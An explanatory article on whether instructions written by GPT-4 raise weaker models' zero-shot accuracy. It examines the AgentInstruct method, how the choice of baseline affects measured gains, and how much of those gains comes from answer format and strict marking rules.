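# Can a stronger model's task instructions raise a weaker model's zero-shot accuracy, and why?

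## Zero-shot accuracy, chain of thought and instructions written by another model

A large language model is a program that continues a given text, called the prompt. The same model can get a question right or wrong depending on how the prompt is worded. Zero-shot prompting means giving the model a task without any solved examples. Zero-shot accuracy is the share of test questions the model gets right when prompted this way.

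People used to write nearly all prompts by hand, but since 2022 researchers have also had language models write them. In one version, a writer model, usually the stronger and more expensive one, writes instructions once for a whole task. A target model, usually weaker and cheaper, receives these instructions before every question and produces the answers. The target model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) don't change, so any change in its accuracy comes from the prompt. The method is attractive partly because of its cost, since the expensive model's instructions can be reused for thousands of questions.

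### One question, three prompts

Researchers use IMDB, a collection of 50,000 film reviews, to test whether a program can tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. One reviewer enjoys Alan Rickman, Emma Thompson and Hal Holbrook in a detective film, complains about a cluttered plot and dull kidnappers, and says the film is worth seeing for the acting. In *Agent Instructs Large Language Models to be General Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Crispino, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) present this review to a model in three ways.

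The plain prompt gave the review followed by the word "Sentiment:". The model answered "Positive", but the review's label in the dataset is negative.

The second prompt added "Let's think step by step", a phrase that *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) made famous. In this method, called zero-shot chain of thought, the model first writes out some reasoning, then a follow-up prompt includes that reasoning and asks for only the answer. The model reasoned that the author found the film worth watching despite its flaws, and it again answered "Positive".

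For the third prompt, the researchers placed task-level instructions above the review. GPT-4 had written these numbered instructions for the whole dataset. They define a review as negative if its rating is 4 or less out of 10 and positive if it is 7 or more. They also include the two permitted answers and advice to consider tone and both stated and implied opinions. The researchers then asked the model to follow the instructions in its reasoning. This time the model took into account that the reviewer recommended the film only for its actors, and it answered "Negative".

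The differences between these prompts matter later. The third both supplies an instruction and asks for reasoning, while the plain prompt does neither. One review is not evidence about accuracy, and a careful human could label this one either way, because the label depends on a star rating that the reader never sees.

### How a program marks the answers

Test sets contain hundreds or thousands of questions, so programs mark the answers. Exact-match scoring counts an answer as right only if its text is identical to the reference answer. Researchers usually relax this rule slightly. On many datasets, Crispino and colleagues used "quasi-exact" matching, which ignores articles, punctuation, capitalization and extra spaces. On arithmetic problems, their program also keeps only the first number in the output.

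Even so, a correct answer can be marked wrong because of how it is written. One arithmetic problem asks for the total weight of peppers a restaurant buys, given about 2.83 pounds of green peppers and the same weight of red ones, both written as long decimals. The target model, Llama-2-70b-chat, added the weights and got 5.66666666666667, then gave its final answer as "5.67 pounds". The reference answer is a 5 followed by a long row of sixes, so the program marked the model's answer wrong. Rounding was reasonable, since the prompt had asked for the shortest form that would still be correct.

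The researchers classified this case as "wrong format", partly because the model had also presented 5.67 as option D of a nonexistent multiple-choice question. They checked 25 wrong answers from the same dataset by hand and attributed six to rounding caused by the request for brevity.

Marking programs can also be too generous. Kojima and colleagues describe a model that writes "probably 375 and 376". Their program takes 375 as the answer, so the model gets full credit for a hedge if 375 is right. A prompt that changes only the form of the answers can therefore raise or lower the score without changing how well the model does arithmetic.

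### The gain, and the baseline behind it

Write A(p) for the percentage of questions that the target model gets right under prompt p. The gain from an instruction is then

gain = A(instruction) − A(baseline)

in percentage points, so that a move from 50% to 60% is a gain of 10 points. The baseline is some other prompt for the same model on the same questions. Researchers choose it, and the choice can decide the result.

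Figures from Crispino and colleagues show this clearly. The first row below averages three target models (Vicuna-13b, Llama-2-70b-chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all weak by current standards) over 29 datasets. The other two rows are for Llama-2-70b-chat alone. MultiArith contains 600 multi-step arithmetic word problems.

| | Plain prompt | Step by step | Instruction | Gain over plain | Gain over step by step |
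|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 datasets, three models | 37.9 | 49.2 | 55.7 | 17.8 | 6.5 |
| IMDB | 43.5 | 89.0 | 94.0 | 50.5 | 5.0 |
| MultiArith | 5.8 | 88.3 | 88.2 | 82.4 | −0.1 |

On MultiArith, the instruction greatly improves accuracy over the plain prompt, but its accuracy differs from that of the fixed step-by-step phrase by only 0.1 points, or one problem out of 600. The comparison with the plain prompt credits the instruction with all of the gain from letting the model reason before it answers. The comparison with the step-by-step phrase removes most of that gain, so it better tests whether the content of the instruction adds anything. It is still an imperfect control because the instruction also tells the model what form the answer should take.

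Small changes in a baseline prompt's wording also matter. Kojima and colleagues tested their plain prompt with two different endings on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require unstated intermediate steps. The model scored 12.7% when the prompt ended with "The answer (Yes or No) is" and 54.3% when it ended with "The answer is". Step-by-step prompts with the same endings scored 54.8% and 52.3%, so step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 42.1 points with the first ending and lowered it by 2.0 points with the second. Guessing would score about 50% on yes-or-no questions, so 12.7% is far too low to reflect ignorance alone. Most likely, many outputs contained neither a "yes" nor a "no" for the marking program to find.

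The choice of baseline prompt can still greatly affect the measured gain with newer models. *STRATEGY-INDUCT* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested o3 mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, on decoding words whose letters had all been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. At its highest reasoning setting, the model scored 98.4% with either a task-level instruction or zero-shot chain of thought. It scored only 24.6% with a third prompt, which asked it to settle on a strategy before solving the problem. The paper attributes the drop to badly formatted answers. If the third prompt were the only baseline reported, the task-level instruction would appear to add almost 74 points, even though it did no better than zero-shot chain of thought.

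### Examples, hints and training

Three other ways of helping a weaker model are easy to confuse with task-level instructions.

Few-shot prompting puts solved examples before the question, so it requires known answers to those examples, while an instruction can be written without them. Examples also show the model what form an answer should take. Kojima and colleagues tried worked examples from the wrong task, a multiple-choice test of common sense. These raised accuracy on multiple-choice algebra questions from 22.4% to 31.9%, close to the 33.5% achieved with the step-by-step phrase. On MultiArith, where the answers are plain numbers, they raised it only from 17.7% to 27.0%, compared with 78.7% for the phrase. The researchers take this as support for the view that models get the format from examples more than the task itself. However, the borrowed examples included written-out reasoning,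 so they may have conveyed more than format. Whether instructions or examples work better seems to vary by task. Crispino and colleagues tested Llama-2-70b-chat on three datasets, and it did better with an instruction than with five solved examples on two of them, and slightly worse on IMDB.

If the stronger model reads each question and writes a hint for it, the hint can contain part of the solution, and the weaker model's score then partly measures the stronger model's ability. A task-level instruction has to work for every question in the set, so it can include a method or general facts but is unlikely to contain the answer to a particular question. Hints also require a call to the stronger, more expensive model for each question.

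Training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs changes the weaker model's weights, so the effect persists without the prompt. Vicuna-13b, one of the target models in the table, had already been trained this way before it was given a stronger model's instructions. Its developers made it by training an older model on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.

### From a fixed phrase to generated instructions

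The modern history of the idea starts in May 2022, when Kojima and colleagues found that the phrase "Let's think step by step" raised the accuracy of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith. They read the jump as a sign of "untapped" abilities in the model. The exact words made a large difference. Accuracy was 57.5% with "Let's think" alone and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!", a little worse than with no phrase. They left open the question of how to produce better phrases automatically.

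In the same month, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) tested in *Instruction Induction* whether a model could infer an instruction from examples. They showed it five pairs of inputs and outputs, such as "Sorry I messed up" and "I apologise for my wrongdoings", and asked what instruction connected them. For this task, InstructGPT wrote an instruction to translate the inputs into more formal language. They graded each instruction by its execution accuracy, the share of 100 new inputs that a model handled correctly when given the instruction but no examples. Across 24 tasks, InstructGPT's instructions reached 65.7% of the score of human-written ones.

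For the task of giving a word's opposite, InstructGPT most often wrote "Reverse the input", and the model following this instruction reversed the letters. For plurals, it sometimes wrote an instruction to add an "s" to each word, but the model following it turned "life" into "lives". That model had apparently recognized the task and did not apply the rule literally. For the task of turning sentences into the passive, the older GPT-3 produced the fragment "The friend wrote the following output:", which describes no task. GPT-3's texts still scored higher than InstructGPT's attempts at a real instruction, and the fragment seems to have led the model to rephrase sentences in the passive. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model understood and followed the text it was given.

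Honovich and colleagues accepted whatever instruction the model produced. That November, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) added a search. Its method, Automatic Prompt Engineer, has a model generate candidate instructions, 50 by default, from a few solved examples. It tests each candidate on labelled questions, drops the weak ones, tests the rest on more questions and keeps the best. The aim is to find the instruction ρ that maximizes the average of f(ρ, Q, A) over questions Q with answers A, where f is usually 1 if the target model's output equals A and 0 otherwise. This is an early case of prompt optimization, an automatic search for a better prompt that uses the target model's scores on labelled examples.

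On the same 24 tasks, the instructions it selected had an interquartile mean score (the average of the middle half of the results) of 0.810, against 0.749 for human-written ones. The comparison somewhat favors the selected instructions, because people had checked the human ones for correctness but had not picked the best of 50 by trial on the target model. In a separate test on six tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy rose as the pool grew from 4 candidates to 128 and matched the human level at 64, so selection accounts for a good part of the result. They also used the search to look for a better version of the step-by-step phrase. The best one began "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and raised InstructGPT's accuracy on MultiArith from 78.7% to 82.0%.

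In the main experiments of both 2022 papers on generated instructions, InstructGPT wrote the instructions and also followed them. In later methods, such as Crispino and colleagues' AgentInstruct, a stronger model writes the instructions for a weaker one. The first question is whether these instructions raise the weaker model's accuracy over a baseline that already lets it reason. The second is whether any gain comes from a clearer answer format, a fuller description of the task, a better procedure, or knowledge that the weaker model lacked. Answering the second question would show whether the weaker model already had the capability.

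## How AgentInstruct has GPT-4 write instructions for smaller models

Crispino and colleagues released AgentInstruct in 2023, and Crispino and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. Before GPT-4 writes the instruction for a dataset, it looks the dataset up on the web. (Microsoft later used the same name for a different method, which Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues describe in *AgentInstruct* and in which strong models create training data for other models.)

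All the models in these experiments date from 2023, so the results don't predict how much a current model would gain from the instructions.

### From a dataset's name to an instruction

For the IMDB film reviews, the researchers started with the dataset's name, the two permitted answers ("Negative" and "Positive") and five reviews without their labels.

GPT-3.5 turns the five reviews into a template that keeps the layout of a question but leaves out its content, so GPT-4 never reads the reviews themselves. The IMDB template contains only the word "Passage:", a gap, and the word "Sentiment:". Other templates reveal more about the task. For AddSub, a set of 395 addition and subtraction word problems, GPT-3.5 produced a word problem with slots for numbers, objects, places and verbs. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the template shows that the passage is a plot summary and that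 the answer should contain nothing extra.

A program then searches the web for the dataset's name and copies the text of the top five results. Judging by their web addresses, only one of the five results for IMDB was about the review collection. The other four concerned IMDb's general database of films, and one of those was a blog post on the database language SQL. The program stores this text in a vector database, which finds passages close in meaning to a query, so GPT-4 doesn't have to read whole pages.

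GPT-4 now receives the dataset's name, the template, the permitted answers and a request to write instructions to help a language model answer correctly. It works in a loop taken from ReAct, an earlier scheme for language-model agents. In each round it writes down a thought, takes an action and reads the result. The action must be either to ask a question about the dataset, which the program answers from the stored pages, or to finish with a completed instruction.

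In the IMDB run, GPT-4 first wrote that IMDb is a large film and television database, but that the template and the two labels suggested a sentiment task. It then sent a query about the dataset's features and labels. The reply listed seven files of film data, such as titles, crews and casts, and mentioned the reviews and the scores that make them positive or negative only at the end. GPT-4 sent a second query about the reviews. According to the second reply, half of the reviews are positive, each film has at most 30, and the collection includes only strongly positive or strongly negative ones. GPT-4 then wrote the instruction.

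GPT-4's instructions have four numbered steps: understand the dataset, analyze the passage, determine the sentiment and select one of the two labels. They include some details that don't help in judging a review, such as the limit of 30 reviews per film. GPT-4 also left out that the collection contains no lukewarm reviews, a fact that could have helped.

Across all datasets, the instructions average about 265 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), or roughly 200 English words. The researchers estimate that writing one takes roughly 7,000 tokens.

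GPT-4 ran with some randomness, so a second run could produce a different instruction. The process also needed some human intervention, as the researchers reran it when it produced no valid instruction and gave a few datasets an alias when the real name didn't help in a web search.

For five datasets the search found nothing relevant, and for three of these it found the wrong dataset. In one task, the model must join the last letters of the words in a name. The search returned a collection of images of capital letters, so GPT-4 wrote an instruction largely about fonts, distortion and 16 numerical attributes of each image. Given the name "Sheree Jackson", the target model repeated much of this in its reasoning but still gave the correct answer, "en".

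A web search can also return the test questions. Crispino and colleagues read GPT-4's intermediate steps and found that it had seen items from at least four datasets or subsets. They argue that this didn't help, because on three of the four, at least one of the simpler prompts beat AgentInstruct for every model, and on the fourth, NarrativeQA, this happened for two models. This is fairly good evidence that leaked questions did not produce the average gains.

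### How the target model uses the instruction

As in zero-shot chain of thought, the target model gets two prompts for each question. The first contains the instructions, then the question, then a request to follow the instructions and write an explanation that ends with the correct answer. The model can write up to 512 tokens. In one IMDB example, a reviewer praises a television version of *Gulliver's Travels*. The model picks out phrases such as "magnificent adaptation", notes one possible criticism (the film departs from the book) and concludes that the review is positive.

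The second prompt repeats the whole first prompt and the model's explanation, then adds a line asking for just the answer. On IMDB, this line asks for the correct label, "Negative" or "Positive", and the reply can be at most five tokens long. On multiple-choice questions it asks for a letter, and on open questions it asks for the shortest answer that would still be correct. The program scores only the reply to this second prompt.

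The wording of the human-written sentences around the instruction has some effect on accuracy. The researchers tried four other ways of requesting the explanation, using Llama-2-70b-chat on AddSub. The original wording scored highest, at 79.5%, and the worst scored 75.2%. Their claim that the method is robust to such changes is only partly convincing, because the worst wording would have reduced the instruction's gain over zero-shot chain of thought (73.2%) from 6.3 points to 2.0. Putting the instruction after the question made almost no difference (80.0%).

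Llama-2 models were also very sensitive to the marker that separates the user's turn from the model's. Without it, they often failed to write any thoughtful reasoning, whether the prompt included an instruction or only the step-by-step phrase.

### The experiment

The 29 datasets, or 53 counting subsets separately, come from the core of HELM, a broad benchmark for language models, and from the reasoning tests that Kojima and colleagues had used for zero-shot chain of thought. The model writes its own answer in 13 of the datasets and chooses among given labels or options in the other 16. Twelve of the 29 also count as reasoning tasks. Most test sets have between a few hundred and 1,000 questions.

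Every target model received the same instructions. In *AgentInstruct*, a web post about the project, Crispino, Montgomery and colleagues write that the agent ran 29 times, once per dataset. But the paper prints separate instructions for many of the datasets' subsets, including each school subject in a set of exam questions, so the agent must have run more than 29 times.

Besides the three main target models, the researchers tested two smaller Llama-2 chat models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights), to see whether size matters.

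The researchers generated each instruction once and ran each target model once because of the cost, so the paper can't show how much the scores would vary if GPT-4 wrote the instructions again. For most datasets, they also checked their prompts and instructions on 50 questions that they left in the final test. They acknowledge that this could bias the results, especially on small datasets.

Researchers may no longer be able to repeat the experiment exactly, because OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the version of GPT-4 that wrote the instructions. They can still test those instructions on the Llama and Vicuna models, since the paper prints the instructions and the models' weights are public.

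### Average results

| Target model | Plain prompt | Step by step | AgentInstruct | Gain over plain | Gain over step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13b | 30.6 | 34.4 | 43.9 | 13.3 | 9.5 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 32.1 | 38.3 | 44.6 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 34.3 | 44.5 | 50.2 | 15.9 | 5.7 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 35.1 | 52.4 | 58.3 | 23.2 | 5.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 17.0 | 4.3 |

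All five models did better on average with AgentInstruct than with either of the simpler prompts. AgentInstruct's average score across the three main models was the highest on 20 of the 29 datasets.

Among the Llama models, the gain from instructions over the plain prompt grows with size, from 12.5 points to 23.2. Nearly all of this growth comes from step-by-step reasoning, which helps large models more. The gain over the step-by-step phrase alone stays close to 6 points at every size. The 7-billion-parameter model scores about the same with an instruction (44.6) as the 13-billion-parameter model does without one (44.5).

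Crispino and colleagues emphasize that Llama-2-70b-chat with AgentInstruct beats GPT-3.5 Turbo by 10.2 points (58.3 against 48.1). In that comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo has only the plain prompt, with neither an instruction nor a request to reason. Llama-2-70b-chat already beats that score with the step-by-step phrase alone, at 52.4. GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 60.8 with the same phrase, so the instructions did not lift the weaker model above the stronger one once both could reason before answering.

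The gain also depends on the type of task. For the three main models, the average gain over step-by-step prompting was 10.5 points on the reasoning datasets, 7.8 on tasks with a fixed set of answers and 5.0 on tasks where the model writes its own answer. Most of that last gain came from Vicuna-13b, which improved by 11.5 points, while GPT-3.5 Turbo improved by 2.7 and Llama-2-70b-chat by 0.8.

These averages combine exact-match scores, scores that give partial credit for overlapping words, and scores for ranking search results, so they are not simply the share of questions answered correctly. Every dataset has equal weight, whether it has 43 questions or 2,750, so one very large gain can move the average a lot. A single dataset about keeping track of a coin as people flip it accounts for 3.2 points of Llama-2-70b-chat's 5.9-point gain over step-by-step prompting.

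### What it costs

The researchers compared accuracy and cost on AddSub. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 79.0% with the step-by-step phrase and 88.1% with GPT-4's instruction. GPT-4 also scored 88.1% when it solved the problems itself step by step, but this cost about ten times as much. Having GPT-4 work on every problem as a ReAct agent did slightly better than AgentInstruct and cost nearly 100 times as much.

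GPT-4 writes AgentInstruct's instruction only once, but the target model reads it twice for each problem, once in each prompt. For an instruction of average length, that is 530 tokens per problem. Over AddSub's 395 problems, it comes to about 209,000 tokens, roughly 30 times the 7,000 used to write the instruction. The method saves money because the cheaper model processes these tokens, and the saving shrinks as the prices of the two models get closer.

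AddSub is a favorable case for the method. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 9.1 points there over step-by-step prompting, about twice its average gain of 4.3, so it would be less likely to catch up with GPT-4 on a typical dataset.

The researchers also tried using the extra computation to generate more answers, with no instruction. They had Llama-2-70b-chat answer each question three times and took the majority answer. AgentInstruct did better by 1.9 to 7.5 points on all three datasets they tried. However, three answers is a small vote, and the paper doesn't test larger ones.

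An instruction also takes up space in the context window, the most text a model can read at once. When the researchers cut Llama-2-70b-chat's window from 4,000 tokens to fewer than 2,048, its score on the long NarrativeQA passages fell steeply because the text no longer fit. Its scores on AddSub and IMDB barely changed.

### GPT-4 with its own instructions

If an instruction mainly transfers something from a stronger model to a weaker one, it should do little to improve the accuracy of the model that wrote it. Crispino and colleagues tested GPT-4 with its own instructions on two datasets.

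| | Plain prompt | Step by step | AgentInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 87.4 | 96.1 | 96.6 |
| AddSub | 79.5 | 88.1 | 88.1 |

When GPT-4 followed its own instructions, it gained half a percentage point over step-by-step prompting on IMDB and nothing on AddSub. The instructions helped weaker models more on the same datasets. Llama-2-70b-chat gained 5.0 points on IMDB, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 9.1 on AddSub.

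The researchers see promise in using one model both to write the instructions and to follow them, because the instructions did no harm. But the results fit better with the idea that GPT-4 could already work out most of what it had written in them. IMDB also left little room to improve, since the best published result was 97.1%. Lack of room doesn't explain the AddSub result, because GPT-4 had reached 95.7% there in other work that gave it solved examples. This evidence is suggestive at most, since it comes from only two datasets with one run of each.

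GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4, could not write coherent instructions inside the agent loop, so the researchers had to request them in a single call without web access. Chen and colleagues, whose later method writes instructions from example questions, also report that smaller models struggle to derive effective ones.

### Seventy-five wrong answers

To see what still went wrong, the researchers read 75 answers from Llama-2-70b-chat that had not earned full marks, 25 each from AddSub, IMDB and NewsQA (a set of questions about news articles). The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

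| Type of error | AddSub | IMDB | NewsQA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect reasoning | 13 | 9 | 2 | 24 |
| "Not factual", including bad arithmetic | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Ambiguous question or answer | 1 | 5 | 11 | 17 |
| Invalid label | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Answer shortened too much | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Other wrong format | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

The first two rows cover mistakes in reasoning and account for 33 of the 75 errors. The other 42 involve the form of the answer or a question without one clear answer. The totals don't represent the model's errors in general, because each dataset contributes 25 errors regardless of how many the model made on it.

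In one AddSub problem, Jason has 18 books and has read nine of them, and Mary has 42. The task is to find how many books they have together. The model subtracted the nine Jason had read and answered 51 instead of 60.

In six other AddSub errors the model chose the wrong operation, and the researchers mention misleading verbs as a cause. GPT-4's instruction for this dataset may be partly responsible. It includes a rule for identifying the operation from the verb, such as "add" for addition and "remove" for subtraction, which fails whenever a problem describes a loss but asks for the original amount. The researchers also note that the model often followed instructions too literally or ignored parts of them.

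In one clear case from IMDB, the model did not follow GPT-4's instruction, which counted a score of seven out of ten as positive. The reviewer gave the film seven and called it decent but not memorable. The model described the review as mixed and answered "Neutral", which was not one of the two permitted labels. Eight of the 25 IMDB errors were of this kind. GPT-4's input stated that the collection contains only strongly positive or negative reviews. The model might have given fewer neutral answers if the instruction had included this.

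In another review, a Disney fan disliked a film but loved the commentary on the DVD. Here the instruction was accurate, but the model misapplied it, taking the praise for the commentary as praise for the film.

AgentInstruct tended to do worse than the plain prompt on summarization, so the researchers read 25 of Llama-2-70b-chat's summaries of news articles. In 24 cases, the model wrote one summary in its explanation and then a different one in response to the second prompt, which is meant to extract the answer the model has already given.

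The researchers examined only errors made with AgentInstruct, so they could identify the mistakes that remained but not the ones the instructions removed. Finding those would require comparing the model's answers with its answers to the same questions under step-by-step prompting.

### The researchers' explanation of the gain

Crispino and colleagues attribute the accuracy gain mainly to better-directed reasoning. In their view, "Let's think step by step" leaves a model to work out how to divide up a problem, while a task-level instruction gives it suitable steps. They point to the reasoning datasets, where the gain over the fixed phrase was largest.

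AgentInstruct's gain over the plain prompt was 23.1 points on tasks in which the model writes its own answer and 13.5 on tasks with fixed answers. The AgentInstruct paper suggests another cause for the gain on the first group, which is that a model can't know the best form for an open answer until it knows enough about the task. If so, much of the gain over the plain prompt would come from giving answers in a better form rather than from better reasoning.

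The researchers also liken the method to knowledge distillation, in which a weaker model learns from a stronger one, usually through training. AgentInstruct transfers the knowledge through the prompt instead. GPT-4 condenses the web material it has read into a short text modeled on how it would solve the task. The researchers believe a weaker model could not organize the raw material as well by itself. They tested this by giving Llama-2-70b-chat the raw material, and the results were mixed.

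The web search can't be essential to every gain. The coin-flip dataset, which contributed so much to Llama-2-70b-chat's average, is one of the three for which the search found the wrong dataset. GPT-4 still wrote a correct method for it, which is to count the flips and answer that the coin is heads up if the number is even. It must have worked this out from the template and its own knowledge.

Crispino and colleagues also read 75 correct answers and judged that the instructions had greatly improved the reasoning. But step-by-step prompting often produces sensible reasoning and a correct answer too, so this doesn't show that the instructions were responsible. In their web post, they list why AgentInstruct works among the questions for further research.

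## How much of the AgentInstruct gain comes from answer format and task description

Task specification means saying what a question asks and which answers will be accepted. Because grading programs reject correct answers in the wrong format, a clearer specification can raise a model's score without making it better at solving the problem.

Crispino and colleagues give the marking rules and the score for every dataset and model in an appendix. Judging by these scores, answer format accounts for much of AgentInstruct's gain, even over step-by-step prompting. Across the 29 datasets, Llama-2-70b-chat scored an average of 5.9 points higher with AgentInstruct than with the step-by-step phrase. Without two of those datasets, Coin Flip and RAFT, the average gain falls to 1.4 points. On both, the model scored well below chance with the step-by-step prompt.

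*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) found a similar effect. It compared minimal prompts with prompts that state the task and list the possible labels, using six models and three classification tasks. The fuller prompts gave higher and steadier accuracy. With minimal prompts, the models often gave every label an extremely low score, so the choice among labels was close to random. The paper argues that the models can do these tasks internally whatever the prompt, and fail only when they produce the output. This is plausible for classification, where the answer is one of a few words, but it may not hold for problems that need several steps.

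### Scores that guessing would beat

Half of the IMDB film reviews are positive and half are negative, so random guessing would score about 50%, but Vicuna-13b scored 5.5% with the plain prompt. Very likely, most of its replies were neither "Positive" nor "Negative", because a model that always gave one of those answers would have to recognize the sentiment of most reviews and then state the opposite to score that low. The plain prompt ended with "Sentiment:" and didn't list the labels. The model could write only five tokens, and the program accepted only the label itself, so a reply such as "Mixed" or "The reviewer enjoyed" would have scored zero.

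Step-by-step prompting and AgentInstruct both list the two labels in their second prompt. Vicuna-13b scored 5.5% with the plain prompt, 69.5% with the step-by-step phrase, and 94.2% with GPT-4's instruction. So 64.0 of the 88.7 points it gained came without any text from GPT-4, and the list of labels probably contributed a good part of those 64.0 points.

In Coin Flip, a coin starts heads up, several people either flip it or don't, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. Llama-2-70b-chat got 5.6% of the 500 questions right with the step-by-step phrase and 99.4% with GPT-4's instruction. All three Llama-2 models scored zero with the plain prompt.

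The marking rule for this dataset is strict. The final reply can have at most four tokens and must be "yes" or "no" with nothing added except punctuation, so "Yes, the coin" would be marked wrong. On BoolQ, another set of yes-or-no questions, the program accepts any reply that begins with the right word, and all five models scored at least 71% with each of the three prompts.

Answering "yes" or "no" at random would score about 50% on Coin Flip, so about 44 of the 93.8 points that Llama-2-70b-chat gained require no ability to track the coin. Vicuna-13b rose from 27.0% to 52.4%, about what guessing would score, so its 25-point gain is not evidence that it could do the task.

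The other 49 points of Llama-2-70b-chat's gain may come from better reasoning, or the model may have tracked the coin correctly even without the instruction and lost marks for how it wrote the answer. Telling which would require reading its step-by-step replies, but the paper prints a worked example only for the instructed prompt. Shuffled Objects also requires a model to keep track of changes, such as people swapping books, but the answer is a letter. Llama-2-70b-chat did worse on this task with GPT-4's instructions, falling from 38.7% to 28.9%, so the instructions did not make it better at tracking changes in general.

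RAFT is a collection of small text classification tasks, and the researchers used 11 of them with 40 questions each. On three tasks with two labels, Llama-2-70b-chat got none of the 40 questions right with the step-by-step phrase. The chance of this happening on one task through random guessing is about one in a trillion. With GPT-4's instructions, the model scored between 85% and 90% on the same tasks. With the step-by-step phrase, the two smaller Llama-2 models averaged 39.1% and 43.0% over the 11 tasks, while the largest averaged 19.8%. The largest model is unlikely to have understood the texts least, so its replies were probably in the wrong form.

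### How the marking rules lose correct answers

On arithmetic problems, the program takes the first number in the final reply as the answer, and on most of these datasets the reply can have at most ten tokens. In one MultiArith problem, Debby has 32 pieces of candy, her sister has 42, and they eat 35, so the answer is 39. If a model begins its reply with "32 + 42 = 74", the program takes 32 as the answer, and the token limit may cut the reply off before it reaches 39.

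On GSM8K, a set of harder school math problems, the model can write up to 400 tokens, enough to show its work. But the marking program still takes the first number in the reply, so a model that writes out a full solution usually gets no credit. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.4% with the plain prompt and 77.8% with the step-by-step phrase. Part of this gain, and of AgentInstruct's gain over the plain prompt, comes from keeping the work out of the reply that is marked.

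On multiple-choice questions, the program takes the first letter of the reply, so it counts "The answer is B" as T. This may explain why, in the appendix, Llama-2-7b-chat scored only 1.2% on AQuA with the step-by-step phrase, compared with 20.9% with the plain prompt and 22.0% with GPT-4's instruction. AQuA is a set of algebra questions with five options, so guessing would score 20%.

That instruction describes the wrong dataset, one of algebra questions based on paintings, and advises the model to think creatively about how art and algebra might intersect. This advice seems unlikely to improve the model's algebra, and its accuracy was close to chance. Yet by the usual comparison, the model gained 20.8 points over step-by-step prompting.

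CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, shows the same problem to a lesser degree. Llama-2-70b-chat scored 71.6% with the plain prompt, 62.4% with the step-by-step phrase and 72.8% with the instruction. Of the instruction's 10.4-point gain over the phrase, 9.2 points only make up for the drop the phrase caused.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that much of models' apparent sensitivity to prompt wording came from how answers were marked. For example, strict matching rejected correct answers that were worded differently. They tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Accepting any reply with the right meaning would probably shrink AgentInstruct's gain over the plain prompt considerably, and might also shrink its gain over step-by-step prompting on Coin Flip and RAFT.

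### What the instructions add

The Coin Flip instruction gives GPT-4's method of counting the flips and requires the final answer to be "yes" if the coin is heads up and "no" if it is tails up.

In the paper's worked example, Llama-2-70b-chat went through the four people one at a time, noting after each whether the coin was heads or tails up, instead of counting the flips. It concluded, "Yes, the coin is still heads up." To the second prompt, it answered only "yes". It used its own method and gave the answer in the right form, so the gain doesn't require the model to adopt GPT-4's method, though one example can't show what happened on the other 499 questions.

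The RAFT instructions mostly explain the labels. In one task, the model reads statements about the possible impact of machine learning papers and must answer either "mentions a harmful application" or "doesn't mention a harmful application". The program would reject a simple "no". GPT-4's instruction gives both labels in full and specifies that the harm must be explicit in the statement and come from the research itself. In another task, the instruction explains that only hate speech against immigrants or women counts. Rules like these define the question, and a capable reader could not always guess them from the text alone.

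But a missing task description can't explain the zeros on RAFT, because the researchers included HELM's task instructions in the plain and step-by-step prompts. Both methods that use a second prompt also list the labels there. The timing of the labels may explain the zeros. With AgentInstruct, the model sees the labels before it reasons, and a human-written sentence asks it to end its explanation with the answer. In the printed examples, the explanation usually ends with one of the labels, and the model only has to copy it.

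The last-letter task shows that an instruction may need very little relevant content. Apart from irrelevant details about images of letters, the instruction for this task has only one step, which restates the question. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 99.8% with this instruction, up from 54.6% with the step-by-step phrase.

GPT-3.5 Turbo probably didn't need the instructions to learn the task, because Llama-2-70b-chat scored 96.0% with the step-by-step phrase, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is the better model on most of the other datasets. A format problem is likely because of how the answers were marked. The researchers noticed that their usual rule was unfair to step-by-step prompting here, so their program removed spaces and punctuation and took the first two letters. This helps with an answer such as "e n", but the program would still read "e and n" as "ea".

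### The reasoning gains, dataset by dataset

Crispino and colleagues explain the gain by saying that instructions guide the model's reasoning, and they base this explanation on the 12 reasoning datasets. The table shows how many points each main model gained on those datasets over step-by-step prompting.

| Dataset | Vicuna-13b | Llama-2-70b-chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Flip | 25.4 | 93.8 | 33.4 |
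| CommonsenseQA | 13.8 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| AddSub | 31.7 | 6.3 | 9.1 |
| Date Understanding | 10.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| AQuA | 7.5 | 2.0 | −2.3 |
| SingleEq | 34.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| GSM8K | 5.1 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| MultiArith | 22.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| StrategyQA | 5.9 | −1.4 | 1.3 |
| SVAMP | 22.0 | −6.3 | −0.3 |
| Last letters | 16.6 | −8.2 | 45.2 |
| Shuffled Objects | −2.1 | −9.8 | 5.2 |
| **Mean of all 12** | 16.1 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
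| **Mean without Coin Flip** | 15.2 | −0.4 | 5.5 |
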